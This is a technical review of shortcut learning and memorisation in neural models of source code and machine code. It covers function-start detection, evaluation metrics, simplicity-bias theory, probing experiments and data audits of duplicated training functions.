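# Shortcut learning and memorised surface patterns in neural models of source code and machine code

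## What models of code read, and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained model reaches correct answers through a feature that only tends to accompany them, and goes wrong once that feature changes. It affects image classifiers, language models, and neural networks that work on computer programs, whether as source code (the text that programmers write) or as machine code (the bytes that a processor executes). In a program, the feature may be a variable name or a run of filler bytes between two functions. Both are surface patterns, which are features visible in a program's text or bytes that can change without changing its semantics (what the program does when it runs).

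Programs are unusually well suited to studying shortcuts because an engineer can rewrite a program heavily without changing the results it returns for the same inputs. Whether two programs return the same results is a fact about the programs, not a matter of human judgement like whether a retouched photograph still shows a cow.

### From source code to bytes

Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, give an example small enough to follow in full. A function called `add`, written in the programming language C, takes two whole numbers, a and b. It returns b if a is zero, a if b is zero, and their sum otherwise. The two checks are redundant, since adding zero changes nothing, but a programmer might well write them.

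A compiler translates this text into instructions for a particular kind of processor, here the x86-64 family found in most personal computers. The programmer chooses an optimisation level, commonly from O0 to O3, which controls how much the compiler does to make the program faster or smaller. According to the manual page *Options That Control Optimization*, the widely used compiler GCC skips most of its optimisation passes at O0, the default, so that a debugger can stop at each statement and show the results the programmer expects.

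At O0, `add` becomes seventeen instructions. They save a register, copy both arguments into memory, compare each with zero, jump depending on the result, load the values back, add them, restore the register and return. At O3, it becomes two instructions, one that puts the sum in the result register and one that returns. The optimised function is 8D 04 37 C3, while the unoptimised one begins 55 48 89 E5 and is many times longer. The two versions do the same thing, but their bytes have little in common except the return at the end.

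Those opening bytes, 55 48 89 E5, belong to the prologue, the instructions at the start of a compiled function that save registers and reserve space on the stack, where a running function keeps its local values. Compilers emit the same few prologues repeatedly, which makes them a good but unreliable sign that a function starts there. From level O1 upward, GCC leaves out part of the usual prologue wherever a function can do without it, and the optimised `add` has no prologue at all. *A Look Back on a Function Identification Problem* (Koo, Park and Kim, 2021) lists other ways in which optimisation makes a function's boundaries harder to identify. The compiler may copy a function into the code that calls it, end it with a jump instead of a return, or split it across separate stretches of memory.

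Compilers tend to start each function at an address divisible by 16 and fill the gap before it with padding. Springer, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) note in *Padding Matters* that this filler is typically the byte CC or the byte 90, repeated. If the four bytes of the optimised `add` began at such an address and another aligned function came next, twelve bytes of filler would lie between them. The processor never executes the filler, so overwriting it with random values would not change how the program runs.

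A compiled file can also carry a table of symbols and debugging information, which makes functions trivial to find because it lists each one's location and length. Software usually ships as a stripped binary, a compiled program with function names and other debugging information removed. Stripping removes the names `add`, `a` and `b`. An analyst trying to work out what a suspicious stripped file does therefore has only its bytes to examine.

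### From tokens or bytes to predictions

A neural network computes with numbers, so the program has to be converted into numbers first. For source code, software cuts the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, symbols) and looks up a list of numbers for each. For machine code, the simplest scheme is one-hot encoding, in which each byte becomes a list of 256 numbers, all zero except for a 1 whose position gives the byte's value. The list doesn't encode the fact that C3 is a return instruction or that a CC between two functions never runs. The network can learn how to use either byte only from the training examples.

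A recurrent neural network, one common design, processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. A bidirectional version works from both ends, so its output for each byte can depend on the bytes before and after it. Springer and colleagues rebuilt a 2015 detector of this type that finds where functions start. It takes 1,000 bytes at a time, scores each byte, and reports a function start wherever the score exceeds 0.38, the threshold that had worked best on the training data.

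The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, lets each position in a sequence draw directly on the other positions. XDA, a transformer for machine code, takes in 512 bytes at once. It first learned to fill in hidden bytes from the surrounding ones, and then learned from labelled examples to mark each byte as the start of a function, the end of one, or neither. A language model that describes source code in words works similarly, but it produces text, one token at a time.

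Four tasks recur in the research on such models:

- Function start detection: finding the bytes in a stripped binary at which functions begin.
- Binary similarity: deciding whether two pieces of machine code do the same job, for instance because they come from the same source.
- Vulnerability detection: deciding whether a piece of code contains a security flaw.
- Code summarisation: describing in a sentence what a piece of code does.

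Bundt and colleagues, who later attacked function detectors with altered compiler output, conjecture that networks of this kind can learn only surface patterns. The training examples contain sequences of bytes or instructions but never the results of running them, and no dataset could cover every combination of compiler settings. A detector trained only on the long form of `add` would find no familiar pattern in the short one. The conjecture is reasonable but far from proven. A person can work out on paper what `add` returns without running it, and a network might in principle learn some of that ability from text alone. Finding out whether a given network has done so requires experiments and a way to score the results.

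### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless for scoring the detection of function starts, because very few bytes in a program are function starts. Springer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary program of 24 bytes in which functions start at bytes 6 and 10. A detector marks bytes 4 and 10. It has one hit, one false alarm and one miss, and it is right about the other 21 bytes. Its accuracy is therefore 22 out of 24, or 92%, the same as that of a detector that never marks anything.

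Researchers therefore use measures that leave out the bytes a detector correctly passed over. Precision is the share of detections that are right, hits / (hits + false alarms). Recall is the share of true cases found, hits / (hits + misses). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Marks bytes 4 and 10 | Marks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
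| Precision | 50% | undefined |
| Recall | 50% | 0% |
| F1 score | 50% | 0% |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall gets an F1 score of 18%, where an ordinary average would give 55%. The choice of score has mattered in practice, as Koo and colleagues found that the accuracy reported for one recurrent detector came from counting every correctly ignored byte as a success.

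A high F1 score still leaves open how the detector earned it.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

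At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also work on a test set drawn from the same source as the training set, so the results cannot show which rule a model learned. Such a test does reveal overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples and nothing else. Detecting a shortcut requires out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data, such as another compiler or another software project.

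In function start detection, one possible shortcut is the rule that a function begins right after a run of CC filler bytes. This rule would find many functions in programs from ordinary compilers. Overwriting the filler doesn't change where the functions start or how they behave, but the rule then finds none of them.

All this assumes that someone has decided what should matter, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes that decision part of a more formal definition. Each task comes with a set of features that count as relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the correct answer is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

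The survey also separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Waterbirds spend time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Padding is like the water, because compilers place it before functions and collecting more ordinary programs would not remove the correlation. A dataset that took all its flawed functions from one project and all its sound ones from another would have a correlation like the signature, since each project's naming habits would reveal the label. Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the task, and padding is good evidence for an analyst who wants to know which compiler built a file.

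### Heuristics, names and memorised examples

Whether a fallible rule counts as a shortcut depends on how much of the decision rests on it and whether other evidence is used when it fails. IDA Pro and Ghidra, two standard tools for analysing compiled programs, find function starts partly by matching byte patterns compiled by experts, including typical prologues. These patterns are heuristics, and users know that they miss some functions and need updating when compilers change. Ghidra also treats any address that a call instruction refers to as the start of a function, so it can still find some functions without a typical prologue. The same prologue would be a shortcut in a network that relied on it alone, scoring well on unoptimised programs but failing badly on optimised ones.

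Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe the information in source code names as "often useful rather than spurious by default". Programmers choose names to fit what the code does, and human-written code in general is repetitive enough to predict statistically, an observation known as the naturalness hypothesis. A model that expects a function called `add` to add will usually be right, as will a human reader. Sometimes the name is the only evidence of what a function does, as when a snippet calls a function whose body is in another file.

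A name is still a surface pattern, because a program that adds will still add if `add` is renamed to `multiply` throughout. A model that then summarises the program as multiplying has relied on the name even though the code it was given contradicts it. Shen and colleagues therefore treat dependence on names as a matter of degree, and ask whether it stays in proportion when names are missing or misleading. That seems the right question, because a model that ignored names altogether would lose useful information.

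A model memorises when it answers from exact or nearly exact stored training examples instead of from a rule that covers new cases. The literature does not always distinguish memorisation from shortcuts. For example, Geirhos and colleagues' illustrations of shortcut learning include a student who does well in a history exam because he learned the chapter by heart. But a model that relies on a shortcut should do well on a new program that has the familiar surface pattern, whereas a model that relies on memory should do well on programs it has seen and lose its advantage on new ones, however conventional they look.

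Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested this on English sentences rather than code. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Language models can often still answer after every noun is deleted. On MNLI, an old and widely copied benchmark, the systems that answered without first reasoning at length kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance; on ANLI, whose makers wrote the items to fool strong models, they kept 14–29%. To check whether memory of MNLI explained the gap, the researchers compared items whose source text had turned up in a large body of training data with items whose text had not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and not all in the same direction. The researchers then prepared 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight language models held up better on new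 items in MNLI's style than on new items without its telltale words, which suggests that they use shortcuts.

That study's design is useful for research on code, although its result doesn't settle anything about programs. The most common test in this research can't separate the two explanations. If a model fails on a benchmark program after someone renames its variables, the new names may have removed a cue, or they may have made a memorised program unrecognisable. Testing the model on newly written programs with ordinary names helps to distinguish between these explanations.

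### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

Renaming is one example of a semantics-preserving transformation, an edit that changes a program's text or bytes but not its behaviour. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines this to mean that, for every possible input, the edited program must return the same value or raise the same error, have the same visible effects on the outside world, and halt if and only if the original does. Nobody can try every input, so in practice the paper accepts an edit if the project's own tests give the same results before and after. This check is weaker than the definition because an edit can change behaviour that no test covers. The risk is small for simple renaming. Shen and colleagues check that only the names have changed, and exclude programs in which a name can affect run-time behaviour.

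An invariance test applies such an edit, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and checks whether the model's output wrongly changes. A sensitivity test changes the correct answer while altering the surface as little as possible, and checks whether the output wrongly stays the same. For example, replacing the plus sign in `add` with a minus sign changes only one character but makes the old summary false. In a function that writes to a block of memory, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the position check can let the function write one place past the end, a classic security flaw.

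*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted both kinds of test from metamorphic testing, an older practice in software engineering, to evaluate language models, and called them invariance tests and directional expectation tests. They are useful partly because they don't require labelled answers, only a known relation between the model's answers before and after the edit. But a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer both times, so the result has to be reported with the model's accuracy on the original inputs.

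Neither invariance tests nor sensitivity tests are enough alone. A vulnerability detector that calls every function safe will pass every invariance test and fail every sensitivity test, while one that changes its verdict at the slightest edit will do the reverse. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) drew attention to the neglected half of the problem, which is that networks can fail to respond to changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then showed that reducing one fault can worsen the other. They made small changes to images that altered the right answer for human judges. Image classifiers hardened against small meaningless changes kept their old answers, and the hardening had made them more prone to this error.

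*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a systematic review, found that the vast majority of studies of code models used only edits that preserve the code's behaviour. Such edits test whether a model's output changes when it shouldn't. There is much less research on whether the output fails to change when an edit does alter behaviour.

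## Theory and small controlled models: why training can favour surface patterns

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a score called the loss. Classifiers and language models mostly use the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ln( 1 / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) )

Here θ stands for all the weights, n for the number of training examples, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) for the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer yᵢ given the input xᵢ. An example adds nothing to the sum if this probability is 1, ln 2 (about 0.69) if it is one half, and much more if the network is confidently wrong. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

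The loss formula depends on the network's answers, not on how it computes them. Two rules that give the same probabilities on every training example therefore have the same loss. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a surface rule and a structural rule can fit the training data almost equally well, so other factors can determine which one the network learns.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 addresses from ordinary compiled programs, half are function starts. The surface rule, that a function starts right after CC filler, is right 98% of the time. A structural rule, which follows calls and jumps to work out where functions must begin, is right 99% of the time. We assume that each rule errs equally often on starts and non-starts, and that the two rules err independently.

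A network that uses only one rule minimises its loss by matching its confidence to the rule's reliability. With the surface rule, its loss is 0.98 × ln(1/0.98) + 0.02 × ln(1/0.02), or 0.098. With the structural rule it is 0.056, and with blind guessing 0.693. Relative to blind guessing, the surface rule therefore achieves 93% of the structural rule's reduction in loss.

Using both rules lowers the loss further, to 0.021. The network can be almost certain where the rules agree, and should favour the structural rule with 67% confidence on the 296 or so of the 10,000 addresses where they disagree. Training therefore rewards a network for keeping the surface cue even after it has learned the better rule.

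If someone then overwrites all the filler with other bytes, the surface rule predicts "no" every time, which is right for the 5,000 non-starts and wrong for the 5,000 starts.

| The network uses | Accuracy before | Loss before | Accuracy after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rule | 98% | 0.098 | 50% | 1.97 |
| Structural rule | 99% | 0.056 | 99% | 0.056 |
| Both, weighted optimally | 99% | 0.021 | 99% | 0.25 |

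The surface network's loss is almost three times that of blind guessing, because it still gives its wrong answers 98% confidence. The network that combines both rules becomes less confident but keeps its accuracy. The collapse therefore comes from never learning the structural rule, or from giving it too little weight, and not from using a surface cue.

Gradient descent can stop short in this way because each example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. Once the surface rule has raised p from about 0.5 to 0.98 on most examples, each of those has 1/25 of its initial effect, and only the 200 or so examples that the rule gets wrong still have a large one. Learning either rule first therefore reduces the pressure to learn the other.

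### Which rule comes first

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple rules before complicated ones. Many researchers credit this tendency, called simplicity bias, for networks' ability to work on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how it can do harm in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if a single threshold separates positive from negative examples, and six if the two classes alternate in seven bands.

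In one of their experiments, each input had 50 numbers. One was a simple feature that could classify 95% of cases with a single threshold. Each of the other 49 was a seven-band feature that could classify every case. Small networks trained on this data scored about 95% on new cases. When the researchers replaced the simple feature with random values, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, so the networks had relied only on that feature. Networks trained without it reached 100%, which shows that they were able to learn the seven-band features.

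The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, more than the simple feature alone allows. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that failed on new cases, which looks like memorisation. In this experiment at least, the networks seem to have learned a shortcut and memorised most of the training cases it got wrong.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset. On their datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed the simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general account of the bias in networks with one hidden layer.

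Simplicity is only one reason why a network may prefer a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built datasets with two hidden features, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often but had a stronger signal. Since the best possible classifier would also make some use of the shortcut, they measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier would.

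Networks could favour a feature that was easier to detect over one that was more predictive. When a shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it too heavily even though it was right only 85% of the time, and this over-reliance was greater in deeper networks. Purely linear networks showed little of this bias, but adding a hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it.

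Their theory for very wide two-layer networks describes the trade-off using two numbers for each feature, its signal strength a and a number μ that grows with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. In the worked example, μ is 2.05 for the 98% rule and 2.33 for the 99% rule, so the network would be more sensitive to a surface cue whose signal was only 13% stronger. The formula depends on several approximations, so the 13% is only an illustration, but it shows that a one-percentage-point advantage in predictivity may matter little.

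All their experiments used artificial data or images. In photographs of birds, for instance, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and reducing the background's size or removing its colour made them better at recognising the bird. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut's availability rises with its correlation with the true answer, so availability and predictivity are hard to separate in a trained network.

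Applying this to code is partly guesswork, but it fits well. Hermann and colleagues count repetition as one way to strengthen a signal. Padding often repeats the same byte many times, and a variable's name appears wherever the program uses the variable. But whether a loop can run one step too far may depend on a single character.

### Why code is fertile ground

Code is also highly repetitive. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured this with n-gram models, which predict the next token only from counts of which tokens followed the previous few in the training text. They scored the models by cross-entropy, which is the training loss above measured in bits per token. On English, the score started at about 10 bits and levelled off just under 8. On ten Java projects it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits. A score of 8 bits corresponds to choosing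 among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to choosing among four.

An n-gram model has no access to what a program does, so its success shows how far surface patterns alone can go. Hindle and colleagues found that such models predict code better than English. Part of this gap comes from brackets, keywords and other fixed syntax, and researchers who later removed these tokens found code only slightly more predictable than English. But syntax can't explain why, in Hindle and colleagues' tests, a model trained on one Java project always predicted held-out code from that project better than models trained on the other nine projects did. Each project thus has its own patterns that even a simple model can learn.

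A perfect structural rule may not exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Nor can any procedure decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P and then returns zero. If P halts, the second program behaves like one that just returns zero; otherwise it never returns. A perfect test for equal behaviour would therefore also decide whether P halts. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

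These theorems only partly explain shortcuts. They rule out a method that is right about all programs, but a method could still be right about nearly all the programs people write, and compilers routinely establish useful facts about program behaviour. Undecidability therefore doesn't explain why a detector relies on padding when the same file contains better evidence. It does mean that real tasks such as binary similarity often lack a clean structural rule that training could find. The experiments below avoid this problem by using programs simple enough that they always finish and researchers can compute the right answer.

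### Exact shortcuts that still break

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines with a fixed, finite set of states. A table δ gives each new state from the previous state and the current input: qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). A simple example is a light switch, where each 1 toggles the light and each 0 leaves it alone. The light's final state depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which is called parity. A recurrent network can follow such a machine one step at a time, but a transformer applies only as many rounds of computation as it has layers, however long the input is.

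Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. Unlike a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, it can be correct on every input. A network can build one by combining instructions instead of tracking the state after each one. For example, "toggle, then toggle" amounts to "do nothing". The network can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 instructions.

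They proved that such logarithmic solutions exist for every finite-state machine. For a large class of these machines, called solvable, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the input. Parity needs a single layer, which counts the 1s and checks whether the count is odd. For the remaining machines, a fixed number of layers in a network of reasonable size can't be enough unless two classes of circuits that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

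Transformers learned solutions of this kind through ordinary training. The researchers trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using inputs of 100 steps. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every machine. Parity required two layers, while the hardest machine, which tracks how five objects have been shuffled, required 13. Training was unstable, though, and the median two-layer run on parity reached only 83%.

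The solutions failed when the data changed. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with inputs of 40 steps, half of them 1s on average, then tested them on inputs with between 5% and 95% 1s. Accuracy dropped sharply as the share of 1s moved away from half, and it also fell on longer inputs. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy in both cases.

The proposed explanation is that the transformer counts the 1s but has learned which counts are odd only for counts it saw in training. In the training data, a count of 20 was common and a count of 35 almost never occurred. Accuracy did fall for rarer counts, as this explanation predicts. Counting the 1s is a sound method, but it became a shortcut in the usual sense because the transformer learned it only for familiar counts.

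They remedied this by training the transformer to write down the machine's state after every step and read it back, and by biasing its attention towards recent positions. The transformer then matched the recurrent network on longer inputs and on inputs with unusual shares of 1s. Writing down the states without the attention bias did not help on longer inputs. The remedy makes the transformer slower, because it must now work one step at a time. The method resembles the training on execution traces that other researchers have tried on real code.

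### Evidence that networks can learn what programs do

Bundt and colleagues conjecture that networks of this kind learn only surface patterns. A similar conjecture about language models is that a model trained only to predict the next token learns nothing about program semantics. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested the language-model conjecture with Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. They used five instructions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick one up) and left out loops and conditions.

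The training set contained 500,000 randomly generated programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Each training text showed five grids before the program ran, the same five grids afterwards, and then the program. It never showed the robot's position between instructions. After training, a transformer with 350 million parameters wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids.

For the first half of training, about 10% of the model's programs were correct. Over the next quarter its programs became more varied, but only 25% were correct. Almost all the improvement came in the last quarter.

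To find out whether the model tracked the robot, Jin and Rinard trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the model's internal activity while it wrote a program. The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle. At the end of the model's training, the simplest probe scored 63% and the most powerful 82%. Over the second half of the model's training, the scores rose with the share of correct programs.

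But a probe is itself a trained network, so the model might store only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to compute the robot's position from it. To control for this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the model's activity the same but changed what the instructions meant, then trained new probes to predict where the robot would have been under the new meanings. If the model stored only a list, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

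| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered meanings, which counts against the idea that the model stored only a list. The gaps are modest for the most powerful probe, though. It reaches 82% with the real meanings and 76% with entirely wrong ones, so not all of the 82% can count as evidence about the model. The small gap for swapped turns matters less, since a probe can often get the swapped path by mirroring the real one.

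Another control tested for memorisation. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the training text never showed the result of running a program with five or fewer. The probes still predicted the robot's state after one to five instructions with accuracy well above chance. Jin and Rinard also found signs of recall. The simplest probe's accuracy on the robot's direction rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, where the model could have seen the answer in training.

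The experiment is good evidence against the claim that predicting text can never teach a network what programs do. It is weaker evidence on whether a network will learn this from ordinary code. The training text included the results of running each program, which stripped binaries lack. The programs were also random, with no variable names, comments or project conventions, so the model had no easy cue to use instead. The probes show that the information was present in the model, but not that the model used it to predict the next instruction.

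### New behaviour and new structure

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) asked a related question about novelty. They enumerated about seven million programs, each an arithmetic formula with one input x and up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root. A transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that produced them.

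Because the researchers had the whole set of programs, they could measure how unusual each one was. They measured syntactic distance by comparing the structure of the formulas, and semantic distance by comparing the shapes of their graphs. For each measure, they trained a model on programs from the central 80% and tested it both on unseen programs from that region and on programs from the outer 20%.

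The model's first attempt was right 13.1% of the time for both familiar and unusual behaviour. Its success rate fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%, when the programs had unusual structure. The model could combine familiar pieces to produce unfamiliar results, but it had trouble combining pieces in unfamiliar ways. Some of the drop in success may be because programs with unusual structure are harder to write, even for a model trained on them.

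The choice of training data mattered at least as much. A model trained on programs chosen for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test problems chosen the same way, but only about 10% of problems chosen by other criteria. A model trained on programs varied in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% of the problems in every test set. Testing only on problems chosen for varied behaviour would have made the first model look much better than the second.

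When the test data differed from the training data, the problems the models solved were also closer to training examples than those they failed. Voigt and colleagues conclude that these models generalise through "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", a blending of nearby examples. But this evidence is a correlation, and a model that had learned general rules imperfectly might also do better near its training data, because it had more training on similar problems.

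### From toy models to large ones

These results probably apply best to the older, narrow detectors. Like the networks in the simplicity experiments, those detectors are small and learn from a limited dataset with a single label for each input or byte. Even for these detectors, the theory shows only that shortcuts are likely. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings apply more widely, but neither they nor Hermann and colleagues tested models on programs.

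The loss argument suggests that large language models differ from small controlled models in important ways. In the worked example, the structural rule's advantage is 100 addresses out of 10,000. The same one-point advantage over a trillion training tokens would be ten billion predictions, which creates far more pressure to move beyond the surface rule. Jin and Rinard's model acquired most of its ability late in training, so stopping the experiment halfway would have led to the opposite conclusion. But scale doesn't help with a cue that, like padding, almost never fails in the training data. Adapting a large model to one task with a small labelled dataset may also bring back the original problem.

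Current coding models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which none of Voigt and colleagues' models did. Liu and colleagues showed that writing down intermediate states can remove a failure that looks like a basic limit of the architecture. Voigt and colleagues also found that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power, but they measured this on models of two to eight layers that answered directly, so it may not hold for current coding models.

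Voigt and colleagues suggest that large models often score above 90% on coding benchmarks because they were trained on so much data that almost any benchmark problem is close to something in it. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it depended on knowing every training example. Testing the suggestion on large models would require finding out what their training data contained.

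## Data audits: duplicated functions and recalled benchmark answers

A data audit checks whether the examples used to test a model also occur, exactly or nearly, in its training data. If a share w of them does, the test score is a weighted average:

measured score = (1 − w) × score on new examples + w × score on repeated examples

A model that has memorised its training data scores close to 100% on test examples repeated from that data. If half the test examples are repeats, such a model will score about 70% overall even if it gets only 40% of new cases right.

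Many audits establish only w, which sets an upper limit on how much memorisation could have contributed to a score. Measuring its actual contribution requires a separate score on new examples, or an experiment that makes the memorised answers useless.

### The same functions in many programs

Most research on function detection has relied on one collection of programs. In 2014, Bao, Burket and colleagues presented *BYTEWEIGHT*, a detector that learns which sequences of bytes or instructions tend to begin a function. It stores these sequences in a tree with a probability at each node, rather than using a neural network. They tested it on the GNU utilities, 129 small programs for jobs such as copying files. Researchers used the same programs for five of the six later detectors that Koo and colleagues list, including the first recurrent network for the task.

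Koo and colleagues audited the 64-bit versions compiled with GCC, which contain about 146,000 functions. They first normalised the code much as ByteWeight does, replacing constants and the targets of calls and jumps with placeholders. Without this step, two copies of a function would rarely match, because addresses differ between programs. Only 17,600 distinct functions (12.1%) remained, each appearing about eight times on average.

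Most of the repetition comes from a library of 776 functions that over a hundred of the tools share. When a tool uses one of these functions, the linker (the program that assembles the final file) also copies in every other function compiled from the same source file. The tool `yes`, which only prints a line of text repeatedly, has 98 functions at optimisation level O1.

Some of the matches are between functions with different purposes. In the archiving tool `ar`, the function `yyset_lineno` stores a line number. In the assembler `as`, `set_allow_index_reg` stores a setting. Both compile to the same seven instructions:

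| Instructions | Effect |
|---|---|
| `push rbp`, then `mov rbp, rsp` | Save a register and set up the stack |
| `mov [rbp-4], edi` | Copy the argument to the stack |
| `mov eax, [rbp-4]` | Load it back |
| `mov [rip+N], eax` | Store it in the program's variable |
| `pop rbp`, then `ret` | Restore the register and return |

The two functions differ only in N, the distance to the variable, which is 378A81 in one and 30FBD8 in the other. Normalisation replaces both numbers with the same placeholder. Koo and colleagues found 16 functions of this form across six programs.

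The ByteWeight paper evaluated its detector with ten-fold cross-validation, a standard precaution. Each of ten groups of files served once as the test set, with the other nine used for training. Averaging over the ten tests protects against a lucky split, but not against duplicates, because copies of the same library functions appear in both the training and test files. When Koo and colleagues took the ninth group as the test set, 91.4% of its normalised functions also appeared in the other groups. A detector that had memorised those functions and found no others would have a recall of 91.4%. If it also found half of the new functions, its recall would be 95.7%.

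Analysts most need a detector for code that nobody has catalogued, and this dataset contained little of it. Library functions do recur in real software, but IDA Pro already ships with a database for recognising them.

Koo and colleagues therefore built a new collection from SPEC CPU2017, a standard suite of benchmark programs, and three other projects. Fewer than 1% of the functions in its test set also appeared in its training set. (Other researchers have since added a dataset of Windows programs.) ByteWeight's developers had reported an F1 score of 98.8% on 64-bit Linux programs, but their published model scored 61.7% on the new collection. A shorter paper on the same audit, Koo, Park and Kim, in *Revisiting Function Identification with Machine Learning*, breaks the F1 scores down by optimisation level. The figures here are for programs compiled with GCC:

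| Detector | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteWeight, as published | 94% | 51% | 33% | 34% |
| ByteWeight, retrained on SPEC CPU2017 | 100% | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Recurrent network, trained on SPEC CPU2017 | 99% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Ghidra, rule-based | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the recurrent network was tested only on the three other projects. Duplicates don't explain the whole drop from 98.8% to 61.7%, because the new programs also differ in size, authorship and compiler version. Memorised functions can hardly account for the published model's 94% score on unoptimised programs that were not in its training data. A shortcut is more likely, because nearly all unoptimised functions begin with the same prologue. The audit showed that memorisation could have produced most of the original score, but the new test suggests that the detector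 mainly relied on a few common prologues.

A 2018 reimplementation of the recurrent network had an accuracy of 99.99% at all optimisation levels, but this figure was inflated by true negatives, the bytes it correctly ignored. Koo and colleagues got a similarly high accuracy on their own data, although precision was 94.5% and recall only 86.1%. In a program with one function start every 200 bytes, a detector with that precision and recall misses one function in seven, but it is still 99.9% accurate because it makes only about one error per 1,000 bytes.

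### Copied source code

Programmers also copy source files from one project to another, often with small changes. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, searched ten research datasets for near copies by comparing the names, numbers and text strings in each pair of files. Although the datasets' creators had already tried to remove exact copies, the share that was redundant ranged from 4.7% to 68.7% across the datasets. The highest figure came from a dataset of single Java methods rather than whole files.

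To measure how much the copies affected the results, Allamanis then trained each model on data that included duplicates and tested it twice, with and without the test files that had near copies in the training set.

| Task and model | Copies in test set | No copies |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token, small neural network (accuracy) | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| The same, names only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
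| Naming methods, code2vec (F1 score) | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Naming variables, JsNice (accuracy) | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Predicting text strings, PHOG (accuracy) | 43.9% | 25.6% |

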